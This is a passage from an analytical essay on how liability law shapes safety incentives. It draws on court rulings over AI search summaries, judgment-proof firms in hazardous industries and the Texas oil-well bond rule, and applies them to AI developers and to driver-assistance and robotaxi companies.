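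Other German courts have taken different positions. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) describes a Berlin decision of June 1 that rejected trademark and unfair competition claims. The court thought users understood AI summaries as drawn from other websites, and did not treat them as the search company's own commercial statements. A Hamburg court, by contrast, held a company responsible in 2025 for something its chatbot made up. Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (2026) notes that a related case from Hamm can be appealed to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

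### The American position

Section 230 protects online platforms from liability for information provided by "another" provider, a description that fits text generated by a company's own model poorly. As of February 2026, Baughman knew of no court that had explicitly extended the immunity to the output of generative AI. Her firm has a stake in the question because it represents a plaintiff suing Google, but the legal scholars Volokh and Bambauer also conclude that Section 230 does not protect AI-generated content.

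Baughman argues that even if a model only rearranges what other people wrote, as AI companies might claim, human writers do the same and courts still hold them liable for libel. Her argument is strongest when the model invents a claim. In a Minnesota case, a solar company alleges that an AI Overview showed customers a false claim that the state's attorney general had sued the company, and cited pages that did not say so. A summary that accurately repeats a user's false post is a harder case, because another person provided that information.

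Judges have not settled where the immunity ends. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* contrasts a 2024 ruling that X kept its immunity when it used AI to moderate posts with rulings that Meta might lose protection when its AI tools enhance advertisements. In July 2026 a Delaware judge refused to dismiss a suit by the activist Robby Starbuck, who says Google's Bard chatbot falsely accused him of sexual assault. According to Claims Journal (2026), the judge relied on ordinary defamation precedents and left AI-specific questions for later. According to Quinn Emanuel, courts have also considered product design claims against AI makers without discussing Section 230.

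Even where the immunity applies, it may now save companies less money. Techdirt, which strongly supports Section 230, reports that a federal appeals court ruled in August 2026 that the law provides a defence against liability, not a right to avoid being sued. A website can still win on this ground, but perhaps only after a longer case. A company can spend heavily on its defence even if it never loses at trial, as DuPont did when it ran up a $40 million legal bill.

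### What liability would do to AI summaries

The people an AI summary defames are usually strangers to the company, like the pedestrians in Shavell's example. They cannot avoid the harm by using a different search engine. Without liability, a false accusation would harm Google only if it made users trust the service less.

Schneier thinks the German ruling could be devastating for AI Overviews if it stands. He calculates that they produce 16,000 wrong summaries every second, based on an error rate of about 10 percent and 5 trillion searches a year. This assumes every search produces a summary. Most errors also do not damage anyone's reputation, so the number of possible claims is far smaller, though it could still be large.

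Google's behaviour in the Munich case looks more like safer design than withdrawal. Google told the court that a machine learning update had removed the disputed text, and later summaries included a warning not to confuse the publisher with a dubious company. Google could also stop showing summaries for searches that pair a name with a word such as "scam", which would withdraw only a small part of the product.

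The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) cites an analysis by the start-up Oumi, which found that 91 percent of the answers were correct, but that the linked sources did not support 56 percent of those correct answers. If Google checked every answer against its linked sources and blocked the unsupported ones, it would therefore remove more than half of the correct answers, unless it also found better sources for them. Google would have good reason to apply such a filter to accusations against named people and companies, where a mistake is costly, but little reason to apply it to recipes.

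### When a service can move abroad

A service facing new liability can stay, move or close. Let R be its yearly profit before legal costs and L its expected legal cost at home. If it moves, it keeps a share f of the profit, still faces a share e of the legal cost, and pays m for the move, spread over the years. Staying is worth R − L, closing is worth nothing, and moving is worth

fR − eL − m

Suppose an escort site earns 10 and faces a legal cost of 15, so it would lose 5 by staying. Moving abroad would cost 1, and only 20 percent of the legal cost, or 3, would still apply. If the site keeps 80 percent of its profit after moving, it makes 4 (8 − 3 − 1). If it keeps only 30 percent, it loses 1 (3 − 3 − 1), so it closes instead.

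Commercial sex sites were unusually well suited to moving abroad. Renting a foreign server was cheap, American users could still open the site, and the host country's government often did not object to the business. The sites' main weakness was payment, because banks and card companies were reluctant to deal with them. Some operators accepted gift cards or virtual currency instead. A government that cannot reach a foreign operator may still be able to reduce f by pressuring payment companies at home.

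Craigslist met none of these conditions. Its personal ads earned nothing, and running them from abroad would still have left its American assets at risk. The companies that moved were mostly specialists with little other business to lose, so the law pushed the activity towards operators who were harder to sue and less willing to help the police.

Google's position is like Craigslist's, on a much larger scale. It has offices and advertising customers throughout Europe, and the Munich court held that its order is not limited to Germany, because European rules require other member states to recognize it. Google could withdraw its summaries from Europe, but it could not escape liability by moving its servers. A small company offering a chatbot from another continent might ignore the same order. If that company were American, it could also rely on a 2010 US statute that bars American courts from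 enforcing foreign defamation judgments that conflict with American free speech protections or Section 230.

Many AI services could be offered from abroad as easily as the escort sites were, and people can also download open-weight models. But a business customer may need a contract, technical support and someone to sue, which a company hiding from foreign courts cannot credibly offer. Liability is therefore more likely to push services abroad when their customers do not care about these things, including customers who want a system that other companies refuse to provide.

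## Oil wells and hazardous industries: risk moved to firms that could not pay

A company can escape liability without moving abroad by leaving its dangerous work to a firm that owns too little to pay for the harm. In 1973 Allied Chemical handed production of the pesticide Kepone to Life Sciences Products, a small company owned and run by two former Allied employees. Alberini and Austin (1999) describe the result in *Accidents Waiting to Happen*. Kepone dust covered the factory floor, and emissions from the plant sometimes stopped traffic nearby. The US Environmental Protection Agency fined Life Sciences $3.8 million, but the company was worth $32 and never paid.

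Studies of American industry suggest that small firms take on risky work when liability rises, although it is less clear that the number of small firms grows. In 2002, Texas tried to address this problem by requiring every oil and gas company to post a bond or other security for cleaning up its wells. Many of the smallest companies left the industry, larger ones took over most of their production, and companies that later closed left the state far fewer wells to clean up.

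### Diseases that appear decades later

A worker who breathes in a carcinogen may not fall ill for decades. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990) argued in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards* that this delay makes liability easier to escape. By the time the claims arrive, a small firm may have paid its profits to its owners and closed, whereas a large company would probably still be in business. The large company can therefore save money by outsourcing the dangerous stage of production to a small supplier.

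To test this, Ringleb and Wiggins studied the entry of small firms into American industries between 1967 and 1980, when liability law was changing rapidly. Entry was especially high in industries where toxic exposure could lead to large claims for workers' long-term illnesses. They concluded that large companies were avoiding liability by passing hazardous tasks to small ones. But a count of new firms does not show whether those firms could have paid a claim or who their customers were.

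Hamilton (1998), in *Taxation, Fines, and Producer Liability Rules*, showed that higher liability can attract new firms even if every firm can pay in full. Suppose that an accident at a firm producing y units causes harm of

b + βy²

where b is the part of the harm that does not depend on the firm's size. In Hamilton's example, the cheapest size for a strictly liable firm is √(b/β). If a change in the law quadruples β, large firms become much more expensive to run and the cheapest size falls by half. Imagine an industry of ten firms that each make 100 units. If higher prices reduce total sales from 1,000 units to 800, the industry now needs 16 firms making 50 units each. All of them are solvent, and they spend more on safety than the old firms did.

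In Hamilton's explanation the new firms take the right amount of care, whereas firms that expect to escape their liabilities take too little. Accident records are therefore more useful than the number of firms for judging which explanation is right.

### Spills at small plants

American states have their own laws on cleaning up hazardous waste sites. Twenty-seven states held polluters strictly liable under these laws in 1987, and 40 did by 1995. The others relied on negligence. Alberini and Austin (1998), in *Strict Liability as a Deterrent in Toxic Waste Management*, compared the number of chemical spills in each state and year, adjusting for the amount of manufacturing and mining.

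States with strict liability generally had 30 to 70 percent more spills than this activity would predict. Small plants, defined as those with fewer than 20 employees, seemed to be responsible. Under strict liability, states with more small plants had more spills of acid and chlorine, but states with more large plants did not. Under negligence, the opposite was true for acid spills. The evidence for other chemicals was weaker. For ammonia, the difference between the two groups of states was not statistically significant, and for industrial solvents, the effect of strict liability disappeared once Alberini and Austin adjusted for the types of factory in each state.

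States with serious spills may have been more likely to adopt strict liability, so these results do not establish that it causes spills. When Alberini and Austin (1999) modelled each state's choice of law as well as its spills, the result reversed, and strict liability appeared to make spills less severe. The published version, Alberini and Austin (2002), reports that it also made them less frequent. Small firms still had more spills in states with strict liability, so the law seems to have worked on average but less well where firms had little to lose.

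This supports only part of Ringleb and Wiggins's argument. Small firms may have specialized in riskier processes, but strict liability did not clearly create more of them. The share of plants that were small went from 67 to 70 percent over the period and was about the same in both groups of states. Large companies may have sent dangerous work to small firms that already existed. The number of employees is also a poor measure of wealth, since a plant with 15 workers may belong to a large company.

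### When hiring a poor contractor does not pay

A contractor with little to lose takes too little care, so accidents become more common, and the company that hired it may have to pay for some of them. Brooks (2002) argues in *Liability and organizational choice* that this cost can exceed what the company saves by using a contractor that cannot pay.

Suppose that an oil spill would cause harm of 1,000. An oil company that runs its own tankers spends 10 on precautions and has a 2 percent chance of a spill, so its expected cost is 30. A contractor with assets of 100 takes no precautions and has a 6 percent chance of a spill. It expects to lose 6, and it adds that amount to its price. If courts make the oil company pay a share s of the 900 that the contractor cannot cover, hiring the contractor costs the oil company

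6 + 0.06 × 900s = 6 + 54s

This is less than 30 only if s is below about 44 percent. If an oil company expects courts to make it pay more than that, it does better to run its own tankers.

Brooks found that oil companies used contractors less in response to the higher liability that followed the 1989 Exxon Valdez tanker spill in Alaska. Higher liability can therefore lead large companies to take risky work back from contractors, provided that victims can hold the hiring company liable.

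### Parent companies and their subsidiaries

A subsidiary lets a company keep control of a risky business while limiting what it can lose. If the subsidiary cannot pay its debts, the parent company generally does not have to pay them. Courts sometimes make exceptions, and *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2020) uses a change in one of them to measure the effect of this protection.

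The exception concerned Superfund, the federal law that makes polluters pay to clean up toxic sites. Cleanup cost an average of $43 million per site. Some regional appeals courts had held a parent liable for an insolvent subsidiary's site if the parent controlled the subsidiary or had the power to. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court ruled that a parent is liable as an operator only if it ran the polluting facility itself. The ruling gave parents new protection in some regions but changed little where courts already used a narrow test.

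Akey and Appel studied plants belonging to nearly 7,000 parent companies, comparing those in the affected regions with plants elsewhere that had the same parent or used the same chemicals. Over the five years after the ruling, toxic ground pollution rose by 5 to 9 percent in the affected regions relative to the others. Output and employment did not change measurably, but plants made 15 to 17 percent fewer changes to their production processes to prevent pollution.

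The increase was concentrated in subsidiaries with weak finances. The ruling made little difference to subsidiaries that could pay for their own cleanup, because they had to do so under either rule. The increase was also larger where the parent was close to financial distress.

The Strategic Management Society's *New Study Suggests Major Chemical Corporations Hide Most Polluting Activities in Subsidiaries* reports that companies that added a layer to their corporate structure had 39 percent higher toxic emissions, a much larger figure. But companies choose their own structures, and those with the dirtiest operations have the most reason to add layers. The *Bestfoods* estimate is more reliable because it is based on a change made by the Supreme Court, not by the companies.

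### The Texas bond requirement

When an oil or gas well stops producing, its owner is supposed to plug, or seal, it. An unplugged well can leak methane and contaminate groundwater. Plugging costs money just when the well has stopped earning any, so an owner with few other assets may prefer to go out of business. The state is then left with an orphan well, one without a solvent owner. By 2002 the Texas cleanup fund faced a potential bill of $540 million, according to a state official quoted in the Oil & Gas Journal's *TIPRO, TRC at odds over independents' bond requirements*.

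The Texas legislature responded in 2001 with a financial responsibility rule covering every operator. Most operators could comply by buying a bond, under which another company promises to pay the state if the operator does not clean up. The House Research Organization's *Amending financial security requirements for oil and gas well operators* (2003) lists the amounts, each covering all of an operator's wells together: $25,000 for up to 10 wells, $50,000 for 11 to 99 and $250,000 for 100 or more. Instead of buying a bond, operators could deposit cash, get a bank letter of credit or, in some cases, pay an annual fee.

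Insurers set premiums according to an operator's finances and safety record (American Economic Association, *Risky business*, 2019). A small operator with a bad record therefore had to improve, pay a high premium or leave.

Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used the rule's timing to measure its effects. Texas operators renew their licences every year, each in a month that the state chooses. The rule took effect in March 2002, but each operator needed a bond only from its next renewal. In September 2002, an operator that renewed in April already needed one, while an operator that renewed in January did not. Both faced the same oil price and economy, and operators with different renewal months were similar in size, so a difference in their behaviour was probably due to the bond.

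Most of these operators were tiny, and two-fifths of them took in less than $87,000 a year. The online appendix to Boomhower's article gives the percentage of operators of each size that left the industry in the year before the rule, the year it took effect and the year after:

| Size of operator | March 2001 to February 2002 | March 2002 to February 2003 | March 2003 to February 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
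| Smallest fifth | 16.5 | 28.3 | 8.4 |
| Second fifth | 9.9 | 22.1 | 6.6 |
| Middle fifth | 8.2 | 13.5 | 5.3 |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4 | 9.2 | 4.7 |
| Largest fifth | 7.0 | 7.1 | 4.3 |

After adjusting for oil prices, Boomhower estimates that the rule raised the overall exit rate that year by about 5 or 6 percentage points, from a normal rate of about 10 percent. A comparison with Louisiana, which did not introduce the rule, gives an estimate of 7.5 points.

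Output also fell by about 5 percent among the smaller operators that stayed (all but the largest fifth) when they became subject to the rule. Licence renewals in other years had no measurable effect.

Many wells changed owners. Among the smallest three-fifths of operators, 15.6 percent of leases (the sites where a company has the right to drill) were transferred in the year the rule took effect, compared with 9 percent in the surrounding years. For their better leases, the rate rose from 3.9 to 12.8 percent. Most of the production went to larger companies with better environmental records. Some high-cost production stopped, and Boomhower suggests its cost to society may have exceeded its value.

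### The effect on pollution and abandoned wells

Companies leaving the industry orphaned about 16 wells a month before the rule and about three a month once it covered everyone. Violations of water protection rules fell by about 23 percent. The improvement came from small operators, while the record of large ones hardly changed. Large operators could already expect to pay for their own damage, so the bond gave them little new reason to be careful.

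Blowouts, which are uncontrolled releases of oil or gas from a well, fell by about 69 percent relative to the number of active drilling rigs. This result is less certain. Half of the blowout records lack the number needed to identify the operator reliably, so Boomhower could not show that small operators caused the fall. When he used Louisiana as a comparison, the estimated fall was 51 percent.

The environmental results are weaker evidence than the results on exit and output because they compare Texas before and after the rule, rather than operators with different renewal months. Boomhower checked the other oil and gas regulations that Texas introduced in 2001 and 2002 and found them mostly procedural. The estimated fall in the share of departing companies that orphaned wells was also almost the same with and without the comparison to Louisiana.

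Boomhower estimates that an orphan well causes roughly $120,000 in damage, nearly all of it from the risk to groundwater. At that value, 13 fewer orphan wells a month would prevent about $19 million in damage a year. These estimates depend on several strong assumptions, including how much Texans would pay to prevent contamination, and they leave out the risk of explosions.

Small producers said the rule would force careful companies out of business. Their trade association supported bonding in principle but complained that the state had given most of them one year to comply instead of the three the legislature intended. Companies that sold bonds could not meet demand, so operators had to tie up hundreds of millions of dollars as collateral. Tony Garza, one of the officials in charge of the rule, replied that the 116 operators then seeking exemptions produced only 0.14 percent of the state's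 oil. He said many of them would never earn enough to plug their wells.

Some careful operators probably left, but the American Economic Association reports that the operators with the worst environmental records left the market altogether. Hamilton's explanation for small firms does not fit this episode well. If Texas had so many small operators only because that was the efficient size, requiring them to prove they could pay should not have driven out so many, unless the bonds were very expensive.

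Operators that left the industry instead of renewing their licences when the rule took effect never posted a bond, so the state had no security for any wells they abandoned. In Resources Radio's *How Do Oil Wells Become Orphans*, the economist Sarah Armitage recommends adequate security "from the very start of a well's life", which would prevent this.

### Bonds that are too small

The rule did not end the problem in Texas. Nearly 8,900 wells there had no solvent owner in 2025, according to The Texas Tribune (2025). One reason is that the bonds are small. The Texas Observer's *Dying Oil Companies' Parting Gift* calculates that a company with 100 wells posts about $2,500 per well, while plugging and cleaning up a typical abandoned well costs $20,000 to $40,000. The bond is $250,000 however many wells the company has, so one with 1,000 wells posts only $250 per well.

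Companies can also sell old wells before the cleanup is due. *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* (Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, 2026) examined hundreds of thousands of wells in four states, including Texas. About 8 percent changed operators in a typical year. Wells that earned little were more likely to change hands, often going to smaller companies. NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026) reports that among wells no longer producing, those that had changed hands were 5 percentage points less likely to have been plugged five years later.

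Some of these sales make sense because small companies often have lower operating costs and can keep a well going when a large company would close it. Wells sold to small companies were more likely to remain in production. But lower operating costs do not explain why the new owners plugged fewer of the wells that had stopped producing.

Bond requirements are also politically vulnerable because operators pay for them immediately, while the savings come years later. Companies drilling on federal land must post at least $500,000 to cover all their wells in a state. In June 2026 the Department of the Interior announced that it would cut this minimum to $25,000 to encourage drilling (Energy Connects' *Trump Administration to Slash Oil-Drilling Bond Amount by 95%*). The $500,000 minimum was still in force in July, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense (2026).

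### AI start-ups, subsidiaries and small deployers

Liability gives a firm a reason to prevent harm only up to the amount that it, or someone who backs it financially, can pay. Suppose the judgment-proof firm in the earlier example is an AI start-up with $10 million in assets. Its product earns $500,000 and has a 2 percent chance of causing a $60 million accident. Safeguards costing $300,000 would cut that chance to 0.5 percent, but under strict liability the start-up would again expect to make more without them ($300,000) than with them ($150,000).

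Now suppose the start-up must also insure the next $15 million of harm, and the insurer checks for safeguards and charges a premium equal to the claims it expects. The start-up would make nothing without safeguards and $75,000 with them, so it would add them. If it had to insure all of the remaining $50 million, it would lose money with or without safeguards and withdraw. If the insurer could not tell whether the safeguards were in place, it would charge the same premium either way, and the start-up would again leave them out. The rule's effect therefore depends on the amount of cover required, the insurer's ability to judge the risk, and whether insurers will sell the cover at all.

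Insurers can judge oil wells more easily than AI products because they can count the wells, measure their depth and estimate the cost of plugging them from thousands of earlier jobs. An AI start-up may have no comparable record, so a poorly designed requirement could exclude it for being new rather than dangerous. The loss could also be greater than in Texas, where larger companies bought many of the existing wells. If a start-up never launches its product, a larger company may have nothing to buy.

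The delay that Ringleb and Wiggins emphasized matters more for some AI harms than for others. If an AI agent deletes a company's files, the company will usually notice while the start-up that sold the agent is still in business. But a patient may not learn for years that an AI system missed a tumour, so insurance for such harms would have to cover claims that arrive after the start-up that sold the system has closed.

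A large developer could put a risky service, such as medical advice, into a subsidiary. Akey and Appel's results suggest that the main danger would be less spending on prevention, especially if the subsidiary had few assets of its own. But the parent would be shielded only from the subsidiary's debts. If the parent trained the model and runs it on its own servers, an injured person may be able to sue the parent directly for a defective product or for its own negligence. The parent would be much better protected if the subsidiary had trained and operated the model itself.

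Small deployers resemble Brooks's contractors. If courts regularly hold developers liable when a deployer cannot pay, developers have a reason to require their customers to carry insurance, supervise risky uses or provide those services themselves. If courts rarely do, a developer can collect fees from poorly funded deployers while victims bear much of the harm. A legislature could then require deployers to carry insurance for particularly dangerous uses, as Texas did for drillers.

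Unlike small drillers, large developers can pay ordinary claims and would lose a valuable business by closing to avoid them. Requiring them to insure against such claims would change little, just as the Texas rule hardly affected the largest operators. They are more like the small drillers when the possible harm exceeds everything they own. Akey and Appel cite three chemical and mining companies that faced Superfund claims of $2.1 billion to $4.8 billion. All three filed for bankruptcy, and the EPA recovered only a fraction of each claim. A bond capped at the same amount for every large company, as in Texas, would do almost nothing about a risk of that size. The required cover would have to rise with the harm a developer's models could cause.

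## Driver assistance and robotaxis: who pays when software is driving

A company that sells driving software can leave most of the legal risk with its customers. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) steers, brakes and changes lanes, but the owner must watch the road and is legally responsible for the driving. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs taxis with nobody at the wheel, so it has no driver to blame. In 2025 a Florida jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million for its part in a fatal crash. Tesla has settled at least five lawsuits since then, but pressure from regulators led to the known improvements to its product names and warnings. Uber and Cruise stopped developing robotaxis after serious crashes, although damages were a tiny part of what their programmes cost.

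### What each company has reason to prevent

Engineers grade driving automation from 0 to 5. Tesla's driver-assistance systems are at Level 2, where software controls steering and speed but the driver must be ready to intervene at any moment. At Level 3, the car drives itself in certain conditions, and the driver may look away until the car signals them to take over. Waymo's taxis are at Level 4 and need no driver within their service area.

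The Japan Times (2025) reports that Tesla has long blamed its customers for accidents at Level 2, pointing out that it warns them to stay ready to take over. Legal experts expected Tesla to lose that defence once it ran taxis without drivers.

This difference affects which safety improvements a company has reason to pay for. A robotaxi operator that pays for every crash saves the full cost of each one that better software prevents. A carmaker that shares the damages with drivers saves only its own share. Like a developer that splits damages with deployers, it may leave out improvements that cost less than the damages they would prevent, unless customers pay more for the safer car. The drivers bear the rest of the cost but cannot change the software. A robotaxi operator also decides where and when its cars drive, and can stop the whole fleet if something goes wrong.

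At Level 2, the maker has to prevent misuse by the driver as well as bad driving by the software. It can limit the roads on which the system works and check whether the driver is watching the road. Many customers dislike being monitored. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, told shareholders in 2025 that texting at the wheel is "really what people want to do" (Rogelberg, 2025, *Elon Musk says Tesla owners will soon be able to text*). So driver monitoring, like child-resistant medicine caps, depends mostly on liability or regulation.

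Making the driver responsible prevents few crashes if the driver cannot supervise well. Aircraft owners took more care after losing the right to sue, but they were trained pilots. TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026) describes people who now rarely drive for themselves. In July 2026 Tesla promoted Full Self-Driving with a video of a 93-year-old customer. In *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer* (Osmonbekov, 2026), a lawyer says that the older people who would benefit most from such a car are often the least able to supervise it.

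### Benavides v. Tesla

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S near his home in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, the company's more basic driver-assistance system. Autopilot limited the car to 45 mph on that road, but McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62 mph while the software kept steering. Then he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car detected a stop sign, a parked SUV and a pedestrian, but it did not brake or sound an alarm. It went through a T-junction and hit the SUV, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it. Benavides Leon died, and Angulo was badly hurt.

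McGee admitted that driving safely was his responsibility and that nothing had stopped him from avoiding the crash. He also said he had expected the car to brake for a parked vehicle. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), Autopilot had locked him out for inattention 23 times in three months, and he often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and carried on using it. Tesla recorded this misuse but did not significantly restrict his access. In its manual, Tesla said the steering feature was only for highways and limited-access roads, but the software let him use it on a two-lane country road.

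The victims' side argued that a safer design would have blocked Autopilot on unsuitable roads, used a camera to check the driver's attention, and braked automatically for obstacles outside the lane. Tesla replied that McGee alone was to blame. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla's appeal, argues that these features were not standard in 2019 and that no car of that year would have prevented the crash. The victims' own experts accepted that McGee might have been distracted by his phone even without Autopilot. The lockouts are harder for Tesla to explain, because suspending Autopilot for longer after repeated misuse would have needed no new sensors.

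Judge Beth Bloom dismissed the manufacturing defect and negligent misrepresentation claims but let the claims about the design and the warnings go to a jury. She held that McGee's carelessness did not automatically make him solely responsible, particularly because he had expected Autopilot to avoid the collision (Stempel, 2025, *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash*).

Tesla had won two California cases at trial in 2023, both brought by people who had been inside the car (Fortune, 2023). Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that Benavides was the first such case in which the victim was a third party. Like the pedestrian in Shavell's example, Benavides Leon and Angulo had not chosen the product or agreed to supervise it.

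The jury assigned 67 percent of the fault to McGee and 33 percent to Tesla. It set compensatory damages at $129 million, of which Tesla owed about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla's total of about $243 million was nearly twice the victims' loss as the jury measured it. If Tesla paid that much in 53 percent of similar crashes and nothing in the others, its average payment would equal the full loss. Punitive damages can restore the incentive that dividing the fault weakens, but a company that wins some trials and loses others will struggle to predict how often it will pay them.

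Tesla may pay less. Michigan Public (2025) reports that Tesla and the plaintiffs agreed before the trial to limit punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. Tesla says this means three times its own share, which would reduce the total to $172 million. The plaintiffs say it means three times the full $129 million, which would leave the award unchanged. Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Tesla appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce lists the case as pending.

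The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the appeals court to reverse the verdict or reduce the punitive damages (Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). A Florida bill to limit the liability of makers of driver-assistance systems failed in committee in March 2026, according to the Chinese news site ifeng (2026).

### What Tesla changed, and why

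Several changes that might look like responses to the verdict came before it or had another cause:

| Date | Change at Tesla | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Recall to strengthen Autopilot's warnings and controls | Federal safety investigation |
| After November 2023 | "Full Self-Driving Capability" becomes "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" | Accusations by California's motor vehicle department |
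| September 2025 | Two California lawsuits over deaths settled | Probably the verdict, weeks earlier |
| December 2025 | Musk says drivers may text in some traffic | Customer demand |
| February 2026 | "Autopilot" dropped from California marketing | Order from the same department |
| March to September 2026 | At least three more lawsuits settled | Probably the verdict |

The 2023 recall followed an investigation by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. NHTSA had found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse of Autopilot seemed to play a part. Tesla sent a software update to about two million cars, and NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that 98 percent had received it within a year or so. The Benavides lawsuit, by contrast, reached a verdict more than six years after the crash.

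The recall fix may have been weak, however. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) opened an inquiry after 20 crashes involving updated cars, and noted that owners had to opt in to part of the fix and could easily reverse it. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reports that when testers covered the cabin camera, they found no difference between the old and updated software in when the warnings began.

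California's regulator clearly influenced Tesla's product names. In December 2025 the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) found both "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" misleading. It threatened to suspend Tesla's dealer licence for 30 days unless the company dealt with the name "Autopilot" within 60 days. The DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) confirms that Tesla complied. In January 2026 Musk announced that Full Self-Driving would be available only by subscription. Bloomberg's *Tesla Driving System FSD Moving to Subscription-Only Model* (2026) says he gave no reason, but his pay depends partly on reaching 10 million subscriptions.

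The verdict seems to have affected settlements most. Carrier Management (2025) reports that Tesla rejected a $60 million settlement offer in the Florida case, about a quarter of what the jury awarded. It had settled other cases before, but Electrek's *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial* describes a pattern of settling fatal cases shortly before trial. The amounts are confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much the verdict raised them.

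Tesla appears, by contrast, to have loosened its driver monitoring. Its cabin camera tracks the driver's eyes, and five strikes for inattention lead to a suspension. But a few months after the verdict, Musk said that drivers could text "depending on context of surrounding traffic", though nearly every state bans texting while driving. Electrek argues that weaker monitoring could increase Tesla's liability, and the evidence about McGee's lockouts supports this. Tesla may also have made safety changes and chosen not to publicize them, partly because plaintiffs could use them as evidence against older cars.

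The money at stake helps explain Tesla's choice. At $99 a month, 10 million subscriptions would bring in almost $12 billion a year, so a $243 million verdict would equal about a week of that revenue. Many such verdicts could add up to far more. Electrek, which is critical of Tesla, puts the company's possible exposure in pending lawsuits at up to $14.5 billion, which is more than a year of that revenue.

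### Why Uber and Cruise left

On March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors had detected her more than five seconds before the crash, but the software repeatedly misclassified her. Uber had also disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking system. The safety driver was watching a television show on her phone.

Uber stopped testing immediately, and Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test in the state. The company settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, but the safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Uber resumed testing in Pittsburgh that December and kept the programme for two more years. It then transferred the loss-making unit to Aurora, another self-driving company, and invested $400 million in Aurora in the deal. The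 crash damaged Uber's reputation and delayed its work, but Uber did not give up the programme until it was trying to cut its losses during the pandemic.

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a robotaxi run by Cruise, which General Motors (GM) owned. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over while she was underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Three weeks later, California suspended Cruise's driverless permits. The state said one reason was that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise halted its driverless service nationwide within days. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the business.

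Cruise reportedly paid the pedestrian between $8 million and $12 million, and its main federal and state penalties came to about $2 million. GM had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, so these payments were roughly 0.1 percent of that. Losing the permits mattered far more, because it stopped Cruise's service in its main market while most of the costs continued. GM may also have feared larger claims in the future, but Waymo faced the same liability law in San Francisco and continued to expand.

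Uber has moved from developing self-driving software to offering rides in other companies' robotaxis, including Waymo's, which leaves more of the legal risk with its partners.

### How safe Waymo's taxis are

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven about 271 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas. Waymo reports that they had 82 percent fewer crashes that caused an injury, and 95 percent fewer that caused a serious injury or death, than expected from average human drivers covering the same distance on surface streets in those areas. In the more serious category, Waymo had about three crashes, compared with an expected 58 for human drivers. These figures include crashes regardless of who was at fault.

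An outside study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research group, found a smaller but still large difference. It compared about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion miles by human drivers in the same places and years. Waymo had 68 percent fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). In Austin, however, its crash rate was higher than human drivers'.

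Insurance claims are closer to what liability costs a company, because they depend partly on who caused the crash. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarizes a study of Waymo's claims over 25.3 million miles. Compared with all human-driven vehicles, Waymo had 88 percent fewer property damage claims and 92 percent fewer injury claims. The reductions were still 86 and 90 percent against new cars with modern safety technology, so older cars in the comparison group could explain only a small part of the gap.

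This is strong evidence that Waymo's taxis are safer than human drivers on the roads they use, which are urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). The evidence on deaths is much weaker, because at the average American rate of roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause only about three deaths over the distance Waymo has covered.

Robotaxis are not all equally safe, even under the same legal responsibility. Osmonbekov reports that Tesla's Austin robotaxis had 14 crashes in 800,000 miles, about eight times the average rate for American drivers. That comparison exaggerates the difference because robotaxi companies must report minor collisions that human drivers often don't report. Even so, the figures don't suggest a safety record like Waymo's.

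Liability also does little about dangerous driving that hurts no one, because nobody can claim damages for a near miss. A regulator has to catch these errors. In November 2026 NHTSA began examining whether Waymo had properly fixed software that broke the rules around school buses, since most of the violations came after the company's 2025 update (CBT News).

### Companies that accept responsibility, and a law that assigns it

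Fortune (2020) reported that an industry group including Ford, GM and Toyota assumed the manufacturer would ultimately be responsible for how a self-driving system behaved. The article suggested that this assumption made Ford and Daimler more cautious than Tesla. Volvo had promised in 2015 to accept full liability for its cars in self-driving mode. Mercedes-Benz made a similar promise for Drive Pilot, a Level 3 system it launched in Germany in 2022, as long as drivers met their duties, such as taking over when alerted.

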